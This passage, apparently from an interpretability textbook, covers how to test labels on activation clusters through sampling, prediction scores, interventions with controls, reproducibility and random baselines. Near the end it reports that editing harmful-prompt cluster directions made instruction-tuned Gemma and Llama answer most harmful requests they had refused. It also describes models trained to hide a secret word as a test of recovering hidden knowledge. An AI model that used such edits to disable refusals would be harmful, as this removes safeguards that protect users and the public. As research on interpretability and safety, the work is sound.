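Suppose leader clustering of one million hidden activations from one feed-forward layer produces a region with 1,000 members. The ten members closest to the region's mean are all weekday names, so someone labels the region "weekday names".

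### Reading from the centre to the edge

All ten tokens fit the label, but they make up only 1 percent of the region. To check the rest, one can sort the members by cosine similarity to the mean, divide them into five bands of 200, and read ten random members of each band in context.

| Members, nearest to the mean first | Weekday names out of ten | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 10 | – |
| 201–400 | 10 | – |
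| 401–600 | 8 | "weekend" |
| 601–800 | 5 | "weekend", names of months |
| 801–1,000 | 2 | names of months, "noon", "annual" |

Weekday names make up 35 of the 50 tokens. The bands are the same size, so about 700 of the 1,000 members should be weekday names, give or take 100. The label fits the members at the centre of the region but is wrong for most of those at its edge.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) samples transcoder features in a similar way. It sorts a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and draws 100 examples, giving extra weight to bins with few activations so that the sample includes both the common weak activations and the rare strong ones.

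The choice of examples also affects the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to label more than 500 autoencoder features from 40 short examples of each. Labels based on the strongest activations were concise and specific but often failed to fit the weaker ones. Labels based on the whole range fitted more of the activations, but some were too broad to be useful. In the weekday region, a labeller who sees all five bands might write "words about time", which fits nearly every member but also thousands of tokens outside the region.

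### The interpretability illusion

A label can also depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe the experiment that Vijayakumar recounts in his survey. They recorded BERT's final-layer output at the special token that begins each sentence, for about 625,000 sentences from four corpora. They call the output's 768 coordinates neurons, but these are not the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer.

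Coordinate 221 seems to represent different things in different corpora. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest values asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one of these corpora would have given the coordinate a clear but misleading label.

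To see how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. In 25 sets, the sentences had the highest values on a coordinate; in 33, they had the highest values along a random direction; and in 29, they were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for coordinates, 82 percent of those for random directions and 14 percent of the random sets. Across the four corpora, each coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average. A clear pattern in the top examples was therefore no evidence that a coordinate was special, because random directions produced patterns about as often.

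The main explanation is that similar sentences are close together in BERT's output space, and each corpus occupies its own part of that space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic. The topic depends on which part of the corpus happens to be furthest out in that direction.

Some directions do keep their meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent along a coordinate. Within a single corpus, this was true of about a quarter of word-coordinate pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It was true in all four corpora for only 1.9 percent of pairs, but chance would produce almost none.

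Regions are less vulnerable to this illusion than directions, because a region's label means only that nearby activations have something in common. But new text can still change what a region contains. If the weekday region came from news articles, running code through the same layer might fill it with variable names such as "date" and "timestamp". It helps to repeat the reading on a second, very different corpus, and to name the corpus in the label if the results differ.

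Another option is to leave the clusters unlabelled, as *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does in its main analysis. The paper applies k-means to a model's hidden states, averaged over each sentence of its reasoning, and refers to the 12 clusters by number. Certain clusters are more common both where the model switches from the best action to a worse one and where it switches from a worse action to the best one. The label "mistake" would fit only the first kind of switch.

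### Predicting members in new text

A good label should let someone who has never seen the region predict which tokens belong to it. Suppose a region is labeled "weekday names", and one million tokens of new text contain 900 weekday names. Of the million tokens, 1,000 fall in the region, and 700 of those are weekday names. A judge who has only the label picks all 900 names. The judge's precision, the share of picks that are in the region, is 700/900, or 78 percent. The recall, the share of the region's tokens that the judge picks, is 700/1,000, or 70 percent.

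The 300 missed members are the other time words at the region's edge. The 200 wrong picks are weekday names in other regions, perhaps because one of those regions contains phrases such as "Black Friday". Reading both groups shows how to improve the label.

Having a language model judge a million tokens for every unit would be expensive, so Paulo and colleagues use two smaller tasks. Each uses 100 passages in which the unit is active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 in which it is not. In detection, the judge decides whether the unit is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the unit.

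Using both tasks helps because they catch different errors. The label "appointments and schedules" could do well on detection, since weekday names often appear in such passages. It would do worse on fuzzing because it doesn't identify which word activates the unit. If the region instead contains weekday names only when they appear in sports reports, the label "weekday names" would do well on fuzzing but could do poorly on detection, provided that some of the inactive passages mention weekdays in other contexts.

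Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection, and 0.60 for simulation, the older method in which a judge predicts the unit's activation on every token. Simulation costs at least five times as much as the other two. These correlations are high enough to compare large sets of units, but an individual label can still have a misleading score.

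The choice of inactive passages can greatly change the result. If the judge recognises 70 of 100 passages from the weekday region and wrongly accepts 1 of 100 random passages, its accuracy is about 85 percent and its precision 99 percent. The random passages could be replaced with 100 near misses, whose tokens lie just outside the region. These might include names of months, weekday names from neighbouring regions and the football club Sheffield Wednesday. If the judge accepts 40 of them, accuracy falls to 65 percent and precision to 64 percent, although the label and the region are the same. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of inactive examples needs more work.

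Samples with equal numbers of active and inactive examples also obscure how often a judge using the label would wrongly accept tokens in ordinary text. One token in 1,000 belongs to the weekday region, so a million tokens would include 1,000 from the region. If the judge correctly accepted 700 of those and wrongly accepted 1 percent of all other tokens, it would make 9,990 wrong picks, for a precision of about 7 percent.

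One can also turn the test around and have a language model write new text from the label. Golimblevskaia and colleagues evaluate their labels with a framework called FADE, which combines this approach with three other measures. Applied to the weekday region, they would ask:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Can a model that has only the label write sentences with tokens in the region? |
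| Responsiveness | Do those sentences activate the unit more than random text does? |
| Purity | Does the text that activates the unit mostly fit the label? |
| Faithfulness | Does changing the unit change the output as the label implies? |

These measures can disagree. Labels that Golimblevskaia and colleagues derived from a transcoder's weights generally scored higher on clarity and responsiveness than labels written from the strongest activations. The weight-based labels scored lower on purity, because the weights can be used to find which individual tokens activate a feature but not how the activation depends on context.

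### Steering, ablation and replacement

Reading and prediction show only that the unit's activity correlates with a property of the text. Testing whether the unit affects the output requires changing the unit and observing what the model does.

The label describes the input, so the test first requires working out what the label implies about the output. At a weekday name, the model is predicting the next word. If the unit represents weekday names, activating it should make the model continue as if it had just read one, perhaps with "morning" or "night", but need not make it produce "Tuesday". The centroids substituted into Qwen had this kind of effect.

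Some units are easier to describe by their output than by their input. Paulo and colleagues mention a feature of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple input description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found one that fires on "on" and certain verbs, and mainly helps to produce phrases such as "the basis of". A test based only on the input would give such features poor scores.

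There are three common ways to change the unit. Let a be the hidden activation at one token, μ the mean of the dataset, c the mean of the region's members before any scaling, and m the direction from μ to c, scaled to length 1:

$$\text{steering:}\quad a' = a + s\,m$$

$$\text{ablation:}\quad a' = a - \big((a-\mu)\cdot m\big)\,m$$

$$\text{replacement:}\quad a' = c$$

Steering adds the direction to the activation with strength s. Ablation removes the part of the activation along that direction that exceeds the average. Replacement substitutes the centroid for the whole activation. In a ReLU layer, steering and ablation can produce negative values, which the layer never outputs, so it is best to set them to zero.

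For the weekday region, a sensible measure is the total probability that the next word is "morning", "afternoon", "evening" or "night". The results below are invented. They use prompts like "We met in Paris" and "We met on Monday", with the change made at the last word. The control makes the same change with other regions of similar size.

| Change | Prompt ends in | No change | Weekday region | Other regions |
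|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Place name | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Ablation | Weekday name | 20% | 15% | 19% |
| Replacement | Place name | 2% | 9% | 3% |

The steering result shows that adding enough of the direction can produce the expected effect, but it is weak evidence of how the model behaves when the direction is present at natural strengths. One should also choose the steering strength on separate prompts from those used to measure the effect, which the SNMF steering test did not do.

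Ablation gives better evidence about ordinary text because it tests whether the model's predictions get worse without the direction. Here the drop is 5 points, compared with 1 for the controls. A small drop could mean the unit matters little, or that other neurons and layers carry the same information. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found low faithfulness in all their experiments. They suggest that changing a single transcoder feature rarely has a large effect because the model is redundant, and that changing groups of features might give a more reliable measure.

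Replacement measures how much of the difference between two situations an activation carries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, uses a score that is close to 1 when the substituted activation recovers most of the expected behaviour and close to 0 when it has little effect. The gap between the place prompts and the weekday prompts is 18 points, and substituting the centroid closes 7 of them, for a score of 0.39. As in the Qwen experiment, a single member of the region might work as well as the centroid, so that is worth testing too.

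### What to compare an effect with

The controls matter because almost any change to a model has some effect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) replaced residual-stream activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 42 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that the model had answered incorrectly. Replacing the activation at the last token with one from a similar question that the model had answered correctly fixed 24 answers. Using one from a random question fixed 13. More than half of the apparent success could therefore come from disturbing the model, because with only two possible answers, any disturbance that flips a wrong answer makes it right.

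A control should change the activation by the same amount as the intervention being tested and be about as realistic. Random vectors are a weak control for steering because later layers may hardly respond to them. Directions towards other regions are better, and a closely related region is the strictest control. If steering towards the region for months raised the probability of "morning" and "night" to 11 percent, the effect would apply to dates in general, even though the average control region only reached 3 percent.

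*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), which replaces the input of a feed-forward layer, adds two technical checks. Replacing an activation with itself should leave the prediction unchanged, and restoring the original input should undo the effect of a change. Passing these checks shows that the code works, but the paper cautions that its replacements do not isolate the property it is studying, because they also change other information in the activation.

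Paulo and colleagues automate the comparison with an intervention score, which measures how much better a language model predicts a feature's label when given text generated with that feature amplified. They compare features using interventions that change the next-token probabilities by the same amount. Otherwise, a strong enough intervention could make any feature look easy to interpret by forcing the generated text to repeat one phrase.

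The autoencoder features had higher intervention scores than random features and random labels, so the scores do reflect a real difference. Features with low fuzzing scores also tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. When a unit does poorly on the prediction tests, it is therefore worth checking its effect on the model's output before discarding it.

### Why an effect is not proof of normal use

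Even with good controls, an intervention can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this with a network of three hidden neurons. Neurons 1 and 3 both copy the input x, neuron 2 is always zero, and the output is 2a₂ + a₃. The network uses only neuron 3, because neuron 1 has no effect on the output and neuron 2 could affect it but is never active.

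For x = 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For x = 3, they are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. Suppose we copy only the part of the activation along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2, (0.71, 0.71, 0), from the run with x = 3 to the run with x = 1. The two activations differ by (2, 0, 2), and the part of this difference along the direction is (1, 1, 0). The new activation is (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 + 1 = 3.

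The output changes exactly as if the direction carried the input, although the network normally computes its output from neuron 3 alone. This happens because the variation in neuron 1, which nothing downstream uses, has activated neuron 2. Ablation has the same weakness. If the average activation is (2, 0, 2), setting the component along the direction to its average changes (3, 0, 3) to (2.5, −0.5, 3), and the output falls from 3 to 2.

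Researchers can detect this illusion by removing the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and repeating the test. In the example, only neuron 2 remains. It is zero in both runs, so copying its value changes nothing. Researchers can also check how much the activations normally vary along the remaining part, since a part that never varies can't carry information.

Another check is to compare the direction's effect with that of the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a direction in a real feed-forward layer that reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7 percent. Replacing the whole layer's activation increased that preference by 8 percent. When part of an activation has a much larger effect than the whole, an unused pathway is a likely explanation, but not the only one, since a direction that the original study had validated also had a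 larger effect than the whole activation. Some researchers argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

A successful intervention also doesn't show that the model stores the property in that place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested this on attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, by searching for interventions to make a model more truthful. Out of 24 heads chosen at random, five could be edited with near-optimal results, and none of the five was good at predicting truthfulness. If about one in five random locations works, success at a chosen location is weak evidence that the property is stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes a similar point about feed-forward layers. A successful edit alone does not show that the edited component is necessary for the behaviour or the best place to change it.

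### Rebuilding the units

A unit that disappears when the method is rerun with a different random seed is risky to treat as part of the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this happens on feed-forward layers. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. A feature counted as shared if its counterpart had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

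Only 42 percent of the features were shared. With 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. Training more autoencoders on the Pythia layer helped only a little, and about 35 percent of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of eight others. Autoencoders with fewer features shared a larger proportion of them.

Shared features had better detection scores on average, but a good label did not guarantee that a feature would reappear. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87.

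A feature may fail to reappear in a second run because the two runs divide the same part of activation space differently, so its absence does not prove that it is noise. Suppose one run produces the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another produces (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 0.67, so a matching threshold of 0.7 would count none of the features as shared.

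Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found evidence of this in the residual stream of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each. On average, a feature had a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable features of different runs covered much the same subspace, though their individual directions differed.

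Removing stable features also did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The labels of unstable features mentioned substrings of words 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features. Recurrence is therefore a useful way to decide which units to study first.

Because leader clustering depends on the order of the text, the direct test is to shuffle the text, build the regions again and look for the closest match to each region. Rumbelow also gives a way to estimate a region's stability from a single build:

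$$D=\log_{10}(n\,c^2)$$

Here n is the number of members and c is their coherence, which is the length of the average of their vectors after each has been centred and scaled to length 1. Coherence is 1 if all members point in the same direction, and 0.71 for two members at right angles. If the weekday region has 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.6, its score is log₁₀(1,000 × 0.36), or 2.56. A region with five members and a coherence of 0.95 scores only 0.65. The larger region scores higher because its mean depends less on which tokens it contains.

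Rumbelow tested the formula on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, building the regions from five orderings of the text at each of three distance limits. A region's stability was the average cosine between its mean and the means of its matches in the other builds. The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68. Stability averaged 0.80 to 0.83 for the fifth of regions with the highest D and 0.59 to 0.62 for the fifth with the lowest.

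Most of this predictive power comes from the number of members, which alone had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.30 to 0.43 for coherence alone. D is also a ranking rather than a probability, and a region's boundary can move even if its mean barely moves. It is safer to rebuild the clusters a few times to check any region that matters to the conclusions, and to use D only to decide which of the other regions to leave out.

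Recurrence does not test the label, either. A region for the word "the" will probably appear in every build, whatever label someone gives it.

### Random networks and word counts

Models with random weights are also useful baselines for testing labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels with fuzzing.

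In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In another control, each occurrence of a word got a new random embedding, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the scores overlapped because a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so a feature can follow that word and get an accurate label. Such a label describes the text correctly, but it isn't evidence of what the model learned.

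The difference between trained and random versions was larger in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that automatic scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. In large models, the variety of tokens that activate a feature distinguishes the two better. Heap and colleagues measured this variety as entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each token's share of the feature's total activation. Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and ln 7, or 1.95, for one that responds equally to the seven weekday names. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones most features continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

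A fully random copy of the model is a fairly weak control for the weekday region, because nothing in it places "Monday" near "Tuesday", so clustering should give each name its own region. Heap and colleagues also used copies that kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. These are a stricter control, because the embeddings may already group the weekdays. If a similar region appears in such a copy, the layer's learned weights are not needed to explain it.

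A control that uses only the text can be just as informative. Rumbelow clustered the last-token activations of the harmful and benign prompts mentioned earlier. In the best layers of the instruction-tuned models, 99 percent of the harmful prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 100 percent in Llama-3.1-8B fell into regions with no benign prompts. But the two sets of prompts came from different collections, so the regions might just have separated the prompts by vocabulary.

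To check whether vocabulary alone could explain the separation, Rumbelow ran k-means on weighted counts of the words and word pairs in each prompt. With 161 clusters, the same as the number of regions in Llama, only 27 percent of the harmful prompts fell into purely harmful clusters, so vocabulary alone is a poor explanation. Word counts ignore most of the word order, though, so the collections could still differ in sentence structure or style.

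The versions of the models from before instruction tuning help answer that objection. In these versions, at most 23 percent of the harmful prompts in Gemma and about half of those in Llama fell into purely harmful regions. They were given the same prompts, with the same style, but separated them much less than the tuned versions did. The difference remained when Rumbelow compared layers with similar numbers of regions. Instruction tuning must have made the models represent the two groups of prompts more differently.

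The equivalent control for the weekday region is a list of seven words. It matches the region exactly as well as the label does, with 78 percent precision and 70 percent recall. Showing that the region represents days and not just these words would require evidence that it separates different uses of the same word, for example by including "Friday" as a day but leaving out Friday, the character in *Robinson Crusoe*.

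### Models with a known hidden word

All these tests judge one unit at a time. They do not measure how often a method finds a feature that exists in the model, because nobody has a complete list of a model's features. One solution is to train a model to have a particular piece of hidden knowledge and see whether the method finds it.

Rumbelow did this with 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, the models mentioned earlier that give clues about a secret word. For each model, she took 500 transcripts and built regions from the residual stream at layer 32, using the two formatting tokens at the start of each reply. She then ran the original model on the same transcripts and kept only the regions that contained none of its activations. Both models read the same text, so the clues in the transcripts alone could not explain these regions.

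To label a region, she ranked the whole vocabulary by the cosine similarity between each token's embedding and the region's mean.

| Result | Models out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Some remaining region ranks the secret word first | 12 |
| Some remaining region ranks it in the top four | 17 |
| Some remaining region's top tokens are the word or related to it | 19 |
| An automatic rule finds a region with the word in the top four | 13 |

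The successes are unlikely to be luck, because even the largest set had only 121 regions, whose top-four lists could include at most 484 of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. Counting the two additional models that bring the total to 19 depends more on judgement, because the region for "book" had "novels" near the top, and the one for "song" had "musicians" and "singers". For "rock" and "salt", no region had a recognisable connection to the word, even in six other layers.

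The count of 19 shows that the information is usually there, but Rumbelow chose the best region for each model by looking for a word she already knew. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model would have to choose a region without knowing the word. The automatic rule considered only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the fine-tuned model and succeeded for 13 models.

In four of the eight failures, a readable region existed but the rule did not select it. The region for "cloud" had only five activations and the one for "blue" had ten, while many of the successful regions had around 300. For "chair", the most heavily used region was associated with "Sure" and "OK", probably because of how the model begins its replies.

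Finding the right region wasn't always enough, either. In a separate test, Rumbelow gave the top tokens of the most heavily used region to a language model trying to guess the secret word. This improved the guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but worsened them for "chair" and "flag". The region for "flag" ranked the correct word first, but the language model often guessed "banner".

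## When a cluster is not a feature

A region can be stable and well labelled but still not correspond to a single feature. Hard clustering assigns each activation to one region, so if an activation is a sum of several features, its region represents a combination of them. How much this matters depends on what the region is used for. Directions in activation space have related problems.

### Combinations and weak features

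Suppose a layer represents three properties of colour words: the colour (ten options), the language of the sentence (five) and the grammatical role of the word (four). If each activation is a sum of one direction per property, 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 directions can describe every token. A clustering that separates every combination needs 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 regions. Adding a property with six options would raise the totals to 25 directions and 1,200 regions.

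The 200 regions preserve all the information about the three properties, but no single region corresponds to French. The French tokens are spread across 40 regions, and identifying those 40 requires labels. A combination that never occurs in the sample has no region, although the 19 directions can still describe it.

With fewer regions, the result depends on how strongly the layer represents each property. Rumbelow argues that coarse regions group activations that share their heaviest feature, and that finer regions divide these groups by progressively lighter features. For example, if colour has a weight of 4, language 2 and role 1, and all 19 directions are perpendicular, every activation has a squared length of 16 + 4 + 1 = 21.

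| What two tokens share | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Colour and language | 20/21 = 0.95 |
| Colour and role | 17/21 = 0.81 |
| Colour only | 16/21 = 0.76 |
| Language and role | 5/21 = 0.24 |

Leader clustering that requires a cosine of at least 0.7 returns ten regions, one for each colour. Requiring 0.9 gives 50 regions, one for each pair of colour and language, and requiring 0.96 gives 200, one for each combination of colour, language and role. No setting gives five regions for the languages or four for the roles. A feature that is always weaker than the others it appears with affects the regions only once the clustering has split the activations by those stronger features.

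Labels may miss a distinction even when the regions capture it. In Rumbelow's example, fine regions separate the grammatical roles of each word, but a labeller who looks for what a region's members share will still report the word. She suggests subtracting a region's nearest neighbours from its mean and labelling the remainder, but she has not tested this.

Clustering in stages is another possible remedy. If all combinations are equally common in the invented layer, one can form the ten colour regions, subtract each region's mean from its members, and cluster the remainders. The remainders no longer depend on colour, so they form five groups, one for each language. Repeating the step gives four groups, one for each role, and the three rounds need only 19 means in total. Real features are rarely this independent. If most of the tokens for "red" came from French text, subtracting the mean for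 red would also remove much of the French feature.

### Three colours in Gemma

Rumbelow tested the combination argument on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with prompts such as "40 (blue) red". Each prompt contains a number from 0 to 99, a background colour in brackets and a different final colour. The colours were red, blue and yellow, which give six ordered pairs, and she used 50 prompts for each pair. She recorded the activation at the final colour, the last token, and clustered the 300 activations at several distance limits.

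She scored the regions with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings by checking whether they agree on putting each pair of prompts together or apart. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

| Percentile p | Regions | Agreement with colour pairs | Agreement with final colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
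| 16 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The three coarse regions match the final colour exactly, and the seven finer ones match the colour pairs almost exactly. A separate search found a setting with six regions, one for each pair, though at least one prompt with a yellow background was grouped with the blue-background prompts. The regions did not match the background colour alone at any setting.

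The seven regions are about equally informative about both colours and do not isolate either one. Six perfect pair regions would score 0.57 against either colour, since each colour merges the pairs into three groups of two. The 0.56 in the third row is therefore not evidence that the seven regions match the final colour better.

In a second version with 200 prompts, yellow appeared only in the background. Half the prompts contained it, but it never got its own region. The coarse setting gave one region for red and one for blue, and the fine setting split each by background colour.

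The experiment is small and favourable to the argument, because Rumbelow read the activation at the final colour. She also knew the correct pairs. Without them, the clustering gives no reason to choose seven regions over five or 29, so the 0.99 shows that a good setting exists but not that a researcher without the pairs would find it.

The distances to other regions contain some of the missing information. With the three coarse regions, the nearest exemplar always matched the final colour, the second-nearest matched the background colour, and the furthest matched the absent one. A researcher who keeps all three distances can therefore recover both colours and their order.

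This works because each background colour is also the final colour of other prompts and so has an exemplar. In the second version, the coarse setting has no exemplar for yellow, so the distance to yellow cannot be checked. In ordinary text, it is also unclear why a region is second-nearest. A token for "crimson" could be close to the region for "scarlet" because the two colours are similar, even if nothing scarlet appears in the sentence.

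### One region in place of an activation

Rebuilding activations from their regions measures how much a single region leaves out. Rumbelow did this for the 203-region dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, again in the residual stream. She replaced each activation with its region's direction multiplied by a coefficient, as in the one-unit autoencoder described earlier.

Explained variance compares the error of the rebuilt activations â with the error from using the dataset mean ā for every token:

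$$1-\frac{\sum\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert a-\bar a\rVert^2}$$

Activations rebuilt from exemplars kept 50% of the variation between tokens, and those rebuilt from region means kept 53%. When the model continued its computation from the rebuilt activations, its predictions scored 0.46 with exemplars and 0.52 with means, where 1 would mean no loss in prediction quality.

A clustering that explains more of the variance could still miss weak features. In the invented layer with 19 directions, colour accounts for 78 percent of the variance, language for 17 percent and grammatical role for 4 percent. The 50 regions for colour and language would explain about 96 percent of the variance but carry no information about grammatical role.

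RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities, tests whether a method can change one attribute without changing the others. For example, a method might copy the part of an activation that is supposed to encode a city's country from a prompt about Tokyo to a prompt about Paris. The cause score measures how often the model then places Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures how often its answers about other attributes, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same.

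| Representative | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region means | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Exemplars | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

By these definitions, an intervention with no effect would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, for an average of 0.5, and the regions scored lower than that. The whole layer is divided into only 203 regions, so many cities probably share a region, and swapping regions often changes nothing relevant. When two cities are in different regions, the swap replaces everything the region represents, including the attributes that should stay the same.

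The result is about a coarse dictionary of general text, so it doesn't rule out editing with clusters. Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of factor analysers on the benchmark's own sentences, and the centres of those mixtures did well at changing facts about cities. Their scores come from a different evaluation and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that regions work better when the clusters are about the entities in question. The centres were not enough for the multiple-choice position. That feature can accompany any subject matter, so given the combination argument, we would expect clusters to have trouble with it.

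### Detection without decomposition

Rumbelow accepts that her method doesn't decompose activations but replies that many tasks don't require decomposition. Finding texts about debugging requires a score that is higher for those texts than for others, whatever else the region contains. Her AxBench results and the regions for secret words support this.

She also used regions to change the behaviour of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. She took the means of regions that contained only harmful prompts and replaced the part of each activation that lay in the space they span with the average benign value. At layer 14, this led Gemma to answer 28 of 32 harmful requests and Llama 29, though both had refused all of them before. When she removed the harmful part without adding the benign one, Llama answered 34 percent of the requests and Gemma none. Removing the same number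 of random directions had no effect, but she did not test replacing them, which would have been a useful control for the swap.

These regions helped, but the intervention used only their means, which defined a set of directions. The regions' boundaries mattered only for selecting those means. The same is true of the AxBench detectors. Much of the evidence that clusters are useful is therefore evidence that clustering can find good directions with little compute.

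The boundaries also predicted the models' behaviour poorly. Of the 78 harmful prompts that Llama answered without any intervention, 75 were in regions containing only harmful prompts, as were 32 of the 34 that Gemma answered. Rumbelow concludes that the models represent harmfulness and that the failure to refuse happens later. It would therefore be wrong to label these regions "refusal", although nearly every refused prompt falls in one.

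Clusters are useful for detecting a property that is strong enough to dominate some activations. They don't help with a property that is present but never dominates, and finding a cluster doesn't guarantee that the property can be edited without affecting whatever else that region contains.

### Features that are not single directions

The combination argument assumes that the alternative to regions is one direction per feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found features that need at least two directions. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if rotating and shifting it can split it into two parts that either vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds, with one direction each, could be parts that are never active together. A feature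 that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

The days of the week are their main example. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, day number d has the coordinates

$$(\cos(2\pi d/7),\ \sin(2\pi d/7)).$$

With Monday as day 0 on the circle, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). They have the same first coordinate, so only the second distinguishes them. But the second coordinate only partly separates some other days, such as Tuesday (0.78) and Wednesday (0.97). Rotating the circle doesn't make the two coordinates independent or mutually exclusive.

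Engels and colleagues found such circles by clustering the directions of sparse autoencoders instead of activations. They grouped directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shape of the resulting points. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility.

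They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. In Mistral's early layers, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of 49 right, so a clear geometric structure doesn't show that a model can compute with it.

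Clustering can give each weekday its own region, but a list of seven regions leaves out that the days belong together and have an order. The same may apply to broader concepts. Shafran and colleagues had a language model compare each of 670 clusters from their mixtures with its three nearest neighbours. In 61 percent of cases at least one neighbour had the same theme, and in 20 percent all three did. Clusters for happiness and surprise, for instance, were parts of a larger neighbourhood for emotions, and the feature, if there is one, would be that neighbourhood.

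### Seven states or a circle

The circle suggests that a position between two days has a meaning, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states.

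They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations of the seven days. Then, at layer 2, they moved the activation at a weekday token along the curve in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Moving activations at layer 28, close to the output, changed the output more smoothly. Part of the pattern comes from the scores of the weekday tokens, but a weaker version remained after they excluded those tokens.

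The positions between days also seemed to carry no information about time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, while a change of the same size in a direction outside the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

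This favours clustering, since regions are best suited to describing discrete states. But Gupta and colleagues also provide some of the clearest evidence for sums. They took web text that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days, which gave seven versions of every context. The activations for a single weekday had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. After they subtracted the average of each context's seven versions, the spread fell to 0.23 and the days formed seven clear clusters.

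The context therefore shifts all seven days by roughly the same vector, as one would expect if the activation were the sum of a day vector and a context vector. Clustering the raw activations in this plane would mix up neighbouring days, which become distinct only after the context vector is removed.

Regions can also fail to capture expressions of uncertainty. For prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", most activations stayed close to one of the two days but moved 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre of the circle as the odds became more even. The nearest region would still be Monday or Tuesday, so the region alone would not show the uncertainty.

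So multi-dimensional features are a good argument against a dictionary of single directions but a weak argument for hard clusters. Engels and colleagues still treat activations as sums, but let each term have several dimensions. They found few interpretable examples and don't know whether more exist. Weekdays are easy to treat as discrete because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

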